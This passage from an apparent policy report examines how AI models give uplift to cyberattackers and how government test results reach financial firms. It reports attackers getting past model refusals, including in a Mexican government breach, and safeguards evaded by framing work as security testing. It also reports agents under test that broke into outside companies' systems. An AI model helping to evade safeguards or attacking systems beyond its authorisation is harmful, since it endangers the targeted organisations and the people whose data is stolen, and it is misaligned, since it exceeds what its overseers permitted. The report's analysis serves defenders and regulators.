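To measure uplift, researchers have to compare attackers who have a model with similar attackers who do not, and few have done so. The best evidence comes from a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation.

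*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people, ranging from novices to people with a technical background, between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing an attack from start to finish.

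Most differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

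The trial was too small to rule out an uplift that would worry a bank. Splitting the 157 participants in half, and then into novices and technical participants, might leave about 40 people in each group. With groups of that size and completion rates near one half, chance can easily produce differences of up to about 22 percentage points in either direction. The harder chains are even less informative, because both groups failed them almost completely, which leaves little to compare.

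In the trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Safeguards slowed participants down but didn't stop them. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

The models had improved by the time the researchers published the trial's results. In June 2026, a month after those results appeared, RAND reported that it had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, while people with chatbots had been given eight hours in the trial. The full set cost less than $20. RAND's staff used simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process hung.

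This makes the trial a poor guide to the uplift novices could get in 2026, which is probably much larger on these challenges. But the follow-up was not a second trial, because researchers ran the agent rather than novices who first had to install it. The target systems also had no active defences.

Hacking contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, set 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the gap may exist because keener or more experienced people chose to enter with AI, or because casual entrants in the human-only group gave up early.

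Reports of the contest differ on who gained most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The two accounts may measure success or group the teams differently. Either way, the contest does not establish whether AI helps beginners more than experts.

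Other studies are smaller still. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour contest and recorded everything they asked their AI assistants. All 41 had AI, so the study shows how people work with it but not how they would have done without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) mainly studied one of its own researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five puzzles with an AI tool. His or her success shows that a beginner can benefit from AI, but a single case can't show how often beginners do.

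### What banned accounts reveal

AI companies can observe some real attackers because they see what their customers ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

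Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About 69% had help developing tools, nearly always malicious software, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is a large part of what AISI's ranges test. So until early 2026, the ranges measured an ability that few of the attackers in Anthropic's data used.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work more easily.

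That may be true, but the study cannot show it conclusively. It covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, and whose activity it could describe in detail. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Claude did part of the scoring. Most importantly, the study includes no attackers who worked without AI, and its score does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

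The account with the highest score belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. Its operators built a harness that let Claude Code explore networks, steal login details and move between systems with little supervision, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number of techniques, but the harness set this campaign apart. This is another reason to doubt that tests with a plain harness show what a determined team could do.

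### Break-ins with AI assistance

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. *When machines attack* summarises the investigation by the security company Gambit Security. The attacker relied on Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find weaknesses, write exploits for them and turn data from hundreds of servers into usable intelligence, which would normally have taken a team of analysts.

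Claude Code executed about 75% of the commands sent to the government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. That figure doesn't measure how much of the damage AI caused, because a person directed the campaign and broke into several of the agencies manually. Claude refused some requests and prompted the attacker for proof of authorisation, but the attacker got around this. Standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have fixed many of the weaknesses.

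Some basic facts of the case remain uncertain. *When machines attack* and SC Media describe a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The stolen records reportedly relate to up to 195 million people, more than the population of Mexico, so they presumably include duplicates or people who have died. If one person did the work of a team, AI helped a great deal, but nobody knows what that person could have done without it.

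In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also had incidents in which models under test attacked outside systems. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that tests models' hacking skills, told Johnson that such episodes should alarm lawmakers. The incidents show that models can succeed outside artificial networks. But they do not measure how much models help real attackers, because no criminal was using the models, and few criminals have an AI laboratory's computing power.

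Evidence of much wider criminal use emerged in the autumn of 2026. ARTEX, a free program released that summer, is a ready-made harness that connects a language model to hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals had used it since at least August against many sectors, including finance. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

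The FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The ARTEX tool generates a lot of suspicious traffic, but it can finish before defenders coordinate a response. The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

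ARTEX users seem to rely more on attacking many targets than on a high success rate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. In another campaign, attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments and compromised at least 162. The known success rates are at most about 4.5% and 7%, though investigators may have missed some victims.

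The US agency CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It says that tools like ARTEX increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC similarly believes the tools do not let attackers do anything that ordinary attackers cannot.

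It is often hard to establish what AI contributed to a particular attack. At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, was "AI-enabled". He did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). His office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. Speed is weak evidence, because ordinary automated programs are fast too.

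### What an attack costs

Cheap attacks let criminals try more often. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. They estimate that it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 with DeepSeek or Grok.

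These estimates may be too high for the expensive models. Aldasoro and colleagues' figures imply that a run with Opus 4.8 costs $1,000 to $2,000, whereas AISI estimated about $85 for a run of the same length with the slightly older Opus 4.6. The difference probably comes from discounts, because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step and providers charge far less for text they have just processed.

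Both sets of figures are costs per attempt. The average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success, so a model that is cheaper per attempt can cost more per success if it nearly always fails. At $5,000 to $10,000 an attempt and 3 successes in 10, Mythos Preview would cost about $17,000 to $33,000 per completed attack on The Last Ones. If detection reduced the success rate to 12%, as in the example above, the cost would rise to between $42,000 and $83,000.

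Criminals, however, prefer cheap models. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control and found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, because they were inexpensive and capable enough, and had no noticeable safeguards when users presented the work as security testing. This suggests that many real targets are easier than AISI's ranges, on which DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly. XBOW's research suggests the same. Ziegler told Johnson that cheaper models used to get lost on long tasks, but can now overtake a leading model because users can afford to run them for longer.

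### Unpatched software

The largest body of evidence on how break-ins begin is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, the US telecoms company. The 2026 edition analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. For the first time in 19 years, this was more common than starting with stolen passwords.

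Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes this to slow patching. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before Mythos Preview and its successors, so those models did not cause them.

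The fall in stolen passwords, to 13% of break-ins, is also partly an artefact, because Verizon changed its method and now counts some kinds of deception separately (Security Point Break, 2026). Mike Greene says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* that stolen passwords also matter in the later stages of an attack. His company, Enzoic, sells protection against them, but the Mexican case and AISI's own ranges support his claim.

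### How far has the threat changed?

People who think frontier models change the threat cite zero-days first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days in real products that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that cheaper tools may favour attackers even if both sides adopt them equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

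Criminals can't necessarily use a model's ability to find zero-days, because the strongest models run behind safeguards. Defenders can use these models too. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Some experts also doubted that Mythos Preview was such a large advance. In American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, the investor Ramez Naam called it a "relatively normal" release, and the security company Aisle reported that small, cheap open models had reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis.

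Aisle's result is weaker than it sounds, because the company tested its models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had already found and published. Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is much harder. Naam's comment also dates from April, before GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy. The reply about safeguards is stronger, but it holds only until open models reach Astra's level, which Haigh expects to happen in 2027.

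Others argue that old weaknesses still matter most, because criminals rarely need a zero-day. The Verizon data, the Mexican case and the statements from CISA and the NCSC all support this view. It also appeals to firms because the remedies are familiar.

But old weaknesses become more dangerous when attacking them takes almost no effort. Many firms have survived with poor security because few skilled people had the time to attack them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November that AI will let attackers exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The median patching time Verizon reports, 43 days, was already too slow when attackers needed weeks to exploit a newly published flaw, and Verizon says AI has cut the time they need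 from months to hours.

The two views are compatible. By December 2026, investigators had found mostly an increase in the speed and volume of real attacks, which fits the argument about old weaknesses. The evidence for a new kind of attack, in which a model finds its own way into a well-protected network, comes mainly from tests and from accidents during tests. That would change if investigators began to find criminals using zero-days that a model had discovered. Such cases will be hard to recognise, because investigators cannot tell from an exploit who or what wrote it and, as Aldasoro and colleagues observe, attackers do not report their methods.

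## How do the results reach financial firms?

Most financial firms learn of government test results like everyone else, by reading what AISI publishes. Other channels usually provide something else, such as advice, reports of particular software flaws, or permission to use a model.

| Route | What a firm gets | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's reports | Scores, test conditions and caveats | Anyone |
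| NCSC guidance and CMORG | Advice on what to do | Anyone for the guidance, the UK financial sector for CMORG |
| CAISI's assessments | Scores for the few models CAISI writes about | Anyone |
| Classified US benchmark | Nothing directly | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearing house | Information about software flaws and fixes | Organisations that volunteer |
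| Developers' system cards | The developer's own account, sometimes with government findings | Anyone |
| Restricted-access programmes | Use of the model itself | Organisations and people the developer accepts |

### Published reports and advice in the UK

AISI's reports contain the most detail. Its report on Zero Energy includes the success rates, the cost of a run and the fault in the router, which a bank could use to judge how worried it should be about the result. AISI publishes to everyone at once, so small insurers, large banks and criminals can all read the same text on the same day.

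A report can come out after the model it covers has been released. For about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, firms that relied on AISI's publications could use the model without knowing how it had performed on Zero Energy.

The NCSC publishes practical guidance to help security managers decide what to change in their own networks after reading that a model took over a simulated one in 15 hours. The NCSC can draw on what it sees at real organisations, which AISI cannot learn from an invented company.

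The Treasury (Britain's finance ministry), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, addressed firms directly in a joint statement. They wrote that current models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. They cited no test for this claim and did not say under what conditions it held. A board that read only the statement would not learn that AISI's best evidence at the time came from networks without defenders, or that the models often failed even on those.

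The three authorities said they would stay in touch with the industry through CMORG, and they pointed firms to its May 14, 2026 webinar on reducing the risks of frontier AI. They also said the statement created no new expectations. Supervisors can also raise the subject in their regular meetings with each bank, though presumably to ask about the bank's defences rather than to pass on test results.

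The joint statement does not mention any arrangement for sharing AISI's unpublished findings with regulated firms. Those findings could still influence the advice firms get. The NCSC works with AISI and attends CMORG, so its staff may know of a result and recommend faster patching without explaining why. A bank that followed the advice would benefit from the result, but it could not check the result or tell whether the advice came from a specific finding or from the NCSC's general caution. AISI probably could not share much more without the developers' consent, because it depends on them for access to their models.

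### What American testers publish

Any bank can read CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But in June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed the executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House restricted CAISI's work. Gizmodo attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal in *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The Standing, a small news site, reports in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to publish nothing more until the government had implemented the order. The site also reports that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. That is probably a mistake, since NIST gave the same figure for all the evaluations CAISI had completed, including some of unreleased models.

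CAISI still published some results in July, in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Because the model is Chinese, CAISI could write about it without revealing anything an American developer had shared in confidence. The assessment includes some average scores for leading American models, but a bank can learn little from an average about the model it uses. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

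Banks learn even less from the classified benchmark, because the June order does not list them among the parties officials may share assessments with. A bank could become a "trusted partner", but that would give it early access to the model, not to the government's findings.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that even the unclassified framework around the benchmark is shared only with participating companies. Officials have nevertheless seen models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that they worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 launch of GPT-5.6. Google said it had also given them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But after the August meeting with developers, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI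 Models* noted that the administration had not explained when testing under the new framework would begin.

If any US government agency passes findings on to banks, it will probably be the Treasury. The department helps develop the benchmark, and its secretary called the heads of the largest banks together in April. It also has a leading role in the government's new clearing house for software flaws.

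### Gold Eagle

The White House launched the clearing house, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. The White House (2026) announcement said that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting vulnerability reports and ranking them by urgency. Accounts differ on who runs it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* names the Treasury as manager, while SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

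The Gold Eagle clearing house carries information about software flaws, not about the skill of AI models. Suppose 30 banks use AI to scan the same open-source program and all find the same bug. Gold Eagle's staff and software should confirm the bug is real, merge the 30 reports into one and decide how urgent it is. A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinating the disclosure and repair of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The program's maintainers write a patch, and every bank that runs the program can install it, including banks that have never dealt with Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

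CISA released this reporting tool in August. It planned to launch a new version of the platform on September 17 and require all reports to go through it after November 17, according to *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, a notice from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University team that coordinates such disclosures. Gold Eagle was therefore past the planning stage well before December 2026, although its managers were still changing the systems around it.

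Gold Eagle is indirectly linked to government model testing. A White House official told reporters that it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for vulnerabilities, so it relies on the same ability that AISI and CAISI measure. But National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that it is separate from the framework for testing unreleased models. A bank that takes part may learn about a flaw in its database software, but it will not learn how much better the next model is at finding such flaws.

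It is unclear how many banks take part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the launch that his department was working with the private sector to protect financial institutions, but the White House did not name any of the companies involved. More is known about how water companies can take part. Their information-sharing centre is a participant and plans to pass on what it learns, and its members can also apply to join directly, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

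Finance has a similar centre, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which member firms warn one another about threats. It could relay Gold Eagle's findings in the same way. This would particularly help small banks, which could receive warnings in a form they already use without dealing with three government departments.

Banks have reasons to hesitate before reporting vulnerabilities themselves. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. For example, if a bank reported a six-year-old flaw in its payment system, an examiner could ask why nobody had found it sooner. If criminals later exploited the flaw, customers' lawyers could use the report to show that the bank had known about it.

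The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of this liability, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein's lawyers advised companies to ask counsel about other protection, such as contract terms, in case the law lapsed or did not clearly apply. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, is also concerned about flaws that have no fix yet. He said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that clearer legal protection would make companies more willing to share.

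A bank must also trust the government to keep its report safe, since a list of unpatched flaws in American banks would be very valuable to a thief. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that a cyber incident in late November hit the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The network is separate from Gold Eagle, but both are part of the Treasury.

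Participation in GOLD EAGLE is voluntary, but according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, banking agencies may eventually want banks to join or at least consider the information it produces.

### System cards and access to the models

Developers sometimes summarise AISI's or CAISI's findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards and is usually published when the model is released. If neither body publishes its own report, that summary may be all a bank can read. However, the developer decides what to include and wants to sell the model. It might report that government testers examined the model but leave out how long they had or how many attempts they made.

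A few banks can test the models on their own systems instead of relying on the reports. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, which provides this access, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *When machines attack* lists the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, among those with access. They joined JPMorgan Chase, a partner since April.

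Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the first partners, reportedly used this access to find around 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, about 400 of them of high or critical severity. A bank that runs a similar search learns about its own code, which AISI's tests don't examine because they use invented networks. The bank would need a separate test to learn how the model would fare against its security team.

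OpenAI relies more on checking who its users are. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber for people whose identity and security work it has verified. Its models are less likely to refuse these users' requests for help with authorised defensive work. In May it extended the programme to GPT-5.5 and gave selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

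The two approaches suited different firms. In spring 2026, a security analyst at a mid-sized bank could ask OpenAI to verify her, but she could get access to Mythos Preview only if Anthropic chose her employer. Anthropic did not open applications until October.

### Small banks and firms outside the US

The programmes include about 150 organisations, while the United States alone has more than 4,000 banks. Small banks outside the programmes still benefit when a large partner finds a flaw in widely used software, because everyone gets the patch, but this does not help with flaws in programs that only they use. Many small banks buy their main systems from outside suppliers, so their suppliers' access may matter more than their own.

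Small banks also have fewer people to act on what a model finds. If a scan turned up 400 serious flaws and the bank's staff could fix ten a week, the work would take 40 weeks. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could help smaller operators that lack the resources to find and respond to flaws alone. Someone else would have to sort the flaws first.

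A small bank also cannot tell whether it would qualify as a trusted partner under the June order. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the government for having no established criteria for that status.

Firms outside the US also risk having the US government cut off their access to models, as it did with June's export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *When machines attack*, officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could let people use it to find software flaws. The Commerce secretary then allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5 again. For the rest of the 19 days that the control lasted, foreign banks could not search their code with Mythos 5, even if they were as careful as the vetted American ones. The government lifted the control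 on July 1, after Anthropic had added a new safeguard.

Access is uneven among foreign countries too. *When machines attack* names 14 countries as new to Glasswing in June. They include India, Japan and Switzerland but none in Africa or Latin America, though the list is not complete. The June order's framework may not help foreign firms. When officials discussed it with developers in August, it was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

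The European Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027, so that Europe depends less on other countries' tests. OpenAI has said it will extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments and cyber authorities. A bank in a country without testers or partners can still read AISI's reports, which are free and available anywhere.

### The dispute over secrecy

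There are good reasons to keep test tasks secret. Campus Technology points out that detailed offensive benchmarks could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Published tasks also stop working as tests. Discussing a chemistry benchmark, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the specific questions but not the general skill.

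Testers can keep tasks secret and still publish results, as AISI does when it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but reports its success rates, test conditions and mistakes. The US administration is more restrictive. Its officials argue that releasing some findings could expose sensitive information and create security risks, according to Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*. They have a point, since a ranking of models by hacking skill helps criminals as well as banks. Scores close to the classified threshold could also help a foreign government estimate that threshold, and a developer that expects bad publicity may give testers less access.

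An unpublished test result is of little use to a buyer. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* argues that saying a model was tested offers limited assurance unless customers know which capabilities the testers examined, what weaknesses they found and what restrictions followed. Because AISI published a full account of Zero Energy, readers could allow for the misconfigured router. If the NSA's classified range had a similar fault, a bank told only that a model had crossed the threshold could not know about it.

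Critics also object to secrecy about the rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the framework does not reveal its criteria, its trusted partners or even which companies the government invited to join. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She said this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

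The dispute reached the courts by early September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. The allegations are unproven, but they are harder to rebut because officials have not published the framework.

The critics have the better argument about publishing the rules. Training on a list of trusted partners would not help a model pass the tests, and an attacker gains little from knowing how a community bank applies to become a partner. Publishing the unclassified framework would let a small bank see whether it had any chance of early access, without revealing any test tasks.

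### Partial disclosure

In their August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could report test results the same way, with a public summary and a classified annex.

People who share unclassified cyber warnings already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels each warning by how far its readers may pass it on. WaterISAC marked its notice about Gold Eagle "clear", which means anyone may read it, while "red" limits a warning to the people who receive it directly. Officials could divide the test results for a new model in a similar way. They might tell the public that the model can take over a small, unmonitored network, and tell regulated firms in confidence which common alarms it usually avoided and which settings stopped it. The tasks themselves would stay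 classified. The confidential version would be the most useful to a bank but also the most likely to leak, because hundreds of firms would hold a copy.

American agencies have turned secret or sensitive work into public advice. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same agencies could write advice for banks, but advice alone would not let a bank compare two models.

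The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks as a partial substitute for openness. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no independent body can catch an error. It suggests that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. A bank still could not read the results, but it would have more reason to believe them. The outside assessment would take time, which is scarce if the government has a model for at most 30 days.

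Officials could also brief bank employees who hold security clearances. Such an employee might learn that a model had defeated a type of monitoring her bank uses. But she generally could not tell the uncleared colleagues who run the monitoring why they should replace it, or explain the cost to an uncleared board. Large American banks are the most likely both to employ someone with a clearance and to have access to the models already.

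## How can a bank use the results in its own defence?

A bank can use a government test result to decide which of its own weaknesses to fix first and how quickly, but not to estimate its chance of a break-in. Supervisors have left banks to work out how to do this. In 2026, British authorities twice told firms how to prepare for frontier models, but did not explain how to use AISI's scores either time.

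### What supervisors ask of banks

In their joint statement of May 15, 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to act in five areas. Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set a direction, and their budgets should account for systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to sort and fix large numbers of vulnerabilities faster and more often, without disrupting services. They should track the outside software and services that connect to their networks, including open-source code. They should limit what an attacker could reach, and be able to recover quickly from a successful attack. The authorities also told firms to consider whether they have the right insurance and whether AI-enabled defences would help them keep pace with AI-driven attacks.

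The authorities said that their statement created no new rules. The duties come from existing operational resilience rules, which require a British bank to identify its important business services, such as payments, and to set the maximum disruption to each that it could tolerate. Ignoring the statement would not in itself break a rule. But if a bank took too long to repair a known flaw and its payments stopped for three days, it might well have broken the existing rules, and its supervisors could point out that they had warned it.

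On September 2, the FCA published a review of how firms were using and preparing for frontier models. Firms said they were finding vulnerabilities faster than they could deal with them. Experts discarded a substantial share of what the models reported, but the remainder could still put heavy pressure on the people who repair and test software. The FCA summarised what firms told it and introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations. The review gave no figures, so a bank cannot use it to judge whether its own backlog is normal.

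The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, is more pessimistic. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) concludes that these models have caused a structural increase in systemic cyber risk and that there is not yet a fully effective way to mitigate it.

The ESRB also cites AISI's results, writing that the latest models could complete every step of The Last Ones, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% on average. That exaggerates the gain, because it compares the new models' best attempts with the old models' average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, so a fairer comparison would be a rise from 34% to 69%.

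*When machines attack*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, compares how financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions have responded. They have mostly avoided new rules for AI-driven attacks and told firms to carry out existing practices faster. The paper's views are its authors' own, not the BIS's, but its table of responses supports this claim.

The authorities differ more in how they follow up. The European Central Bank wrote to bank chief executives to ask them to use existing AI tools to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, set up a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing a framework for testing how well banks respond to attacks and recover from them.

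| Text | Date | Does it create duties for banks? |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | In force before 2026 | Yes |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies since January 2025 | Yes |
| Joint statement by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | May 15, 2026 | No, it restates existing messages |
| ESRB report | July 2026 | No, it analyses the risk |
| FCA review | September 2, 2026 | No, it summarises what firms reported |
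| *When machines attack* | September 2026 | No, it is a research paper |
| NCSC advice | December 2026 | No, it is technical advice |

### The NCSC's December advice

Peter Haigh of the NCSC published advice for all organisations alongside AISI's Zero Energy results. According to Help Net Security's summary, they should take services off the public internet unless they need to be there, and know who owns each one that remains. They should monitor continuously for signs of an intruder and plan how to isolate and recover systems. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, its owner should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume an attacker may already be inside. Haigh also recommends protecting administrator accounts, testing backups, holding rehearsals and using passkeys, which let people log in without a password that a criminal could steal.

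His most demanding advice is to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Help Net Security reports this target without qualification, while Infosecurity Magazine and Diario TI limit it to systems that have to stay connected to the internet. The narrower version is much more practical, and it gives a bank a strong reason to disconnect what it can. A bank that closes 40 of its 90 internet-facing services has to meet the target for only 50.

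Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Diario TI adds that they should reconsider risks they have already accepted. Banks keep lists of such risks, which they accepted because removing them would cost too much. For example, a bank may have decided in 2024 not to pay staff to watch its network at weekends, because few criminals had the skill to do much damage in two days. That assumption about criminals' skill is now doubtful.

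Haigh acknowledged that none of the measures is new. He said the new element is "the urgency with which these need to be implemented and assured".

### Comparing the test network with the bank's own

A bank can apply a test result to its own network in five steps. It records the conditions of the test, compares the test network's security controls with its own one by one, decides which attacks have become more plausible, sets a deadline for being ready, and lists the events that would lead it to reassess.

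Calderbrook Bank, a mid-sized British bank, is fictional, as are all the figures about it. In December 2026, its security manager reads about Zero Energy. She notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the goal was to recover one administrator's scrambled password. She then puts the remaining conditions in a table next to Calderbrook's own.

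| | Zero Energy | Calderbrook (invented) | Calderbrook compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Inside, within reach of internal servers, no login | An infected contractor's laptop would have similar reach | About the same |
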